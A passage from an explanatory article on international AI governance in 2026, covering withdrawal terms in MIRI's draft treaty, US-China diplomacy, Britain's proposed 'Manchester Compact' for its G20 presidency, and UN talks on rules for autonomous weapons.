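MIRI's draft has a notice period of twelve months, during which the departing state would have to help remove its own capacity to build superintelligence. It could face protective actions afterwards if it tried to rebuild that capacity. These terms protect the remaining members by preventing a state from leaving with its AI chips. However, they also make joining much harder to reverse, somewhat as Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons was once the last warheads had left. A hesitant government would find the four-month rule easier to accept because it makes leaving easier, but its rivals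 would trust that rule less for the same reason.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft in one step. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, test inspection methods together and only later negotiate limits. By September 2026, catastrophic AI risks had reached the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two met in Shenzhen in November but did not resolve their disputes over chips.

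Britain is trying a broader forum, the G20 group of major economies. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. It also says that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

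The announcement offers other countries access to the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models. This is a small but practical inducement. The announcement includes no penalty for countries that stay out and no limit on training.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to join. The lack of penalties should make that easier, because signing would place little burden on either of them, but the compact could then resemble Pax Silica, with many signatures and few duties. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. If Martin is right that a leader is more convincing when it accepts burdens first, that order weakens Britain's case.

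On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

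Under the convention behind these talks, each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and there are no trade penalties for the rest. The convention also works by consensus, so a reluctant state can do more to avoid strict rules by taking part and blocking them than by staying away. A smaller group of governments could write stricter rules on its own, but it would then need a way to bring in the states it had left out.
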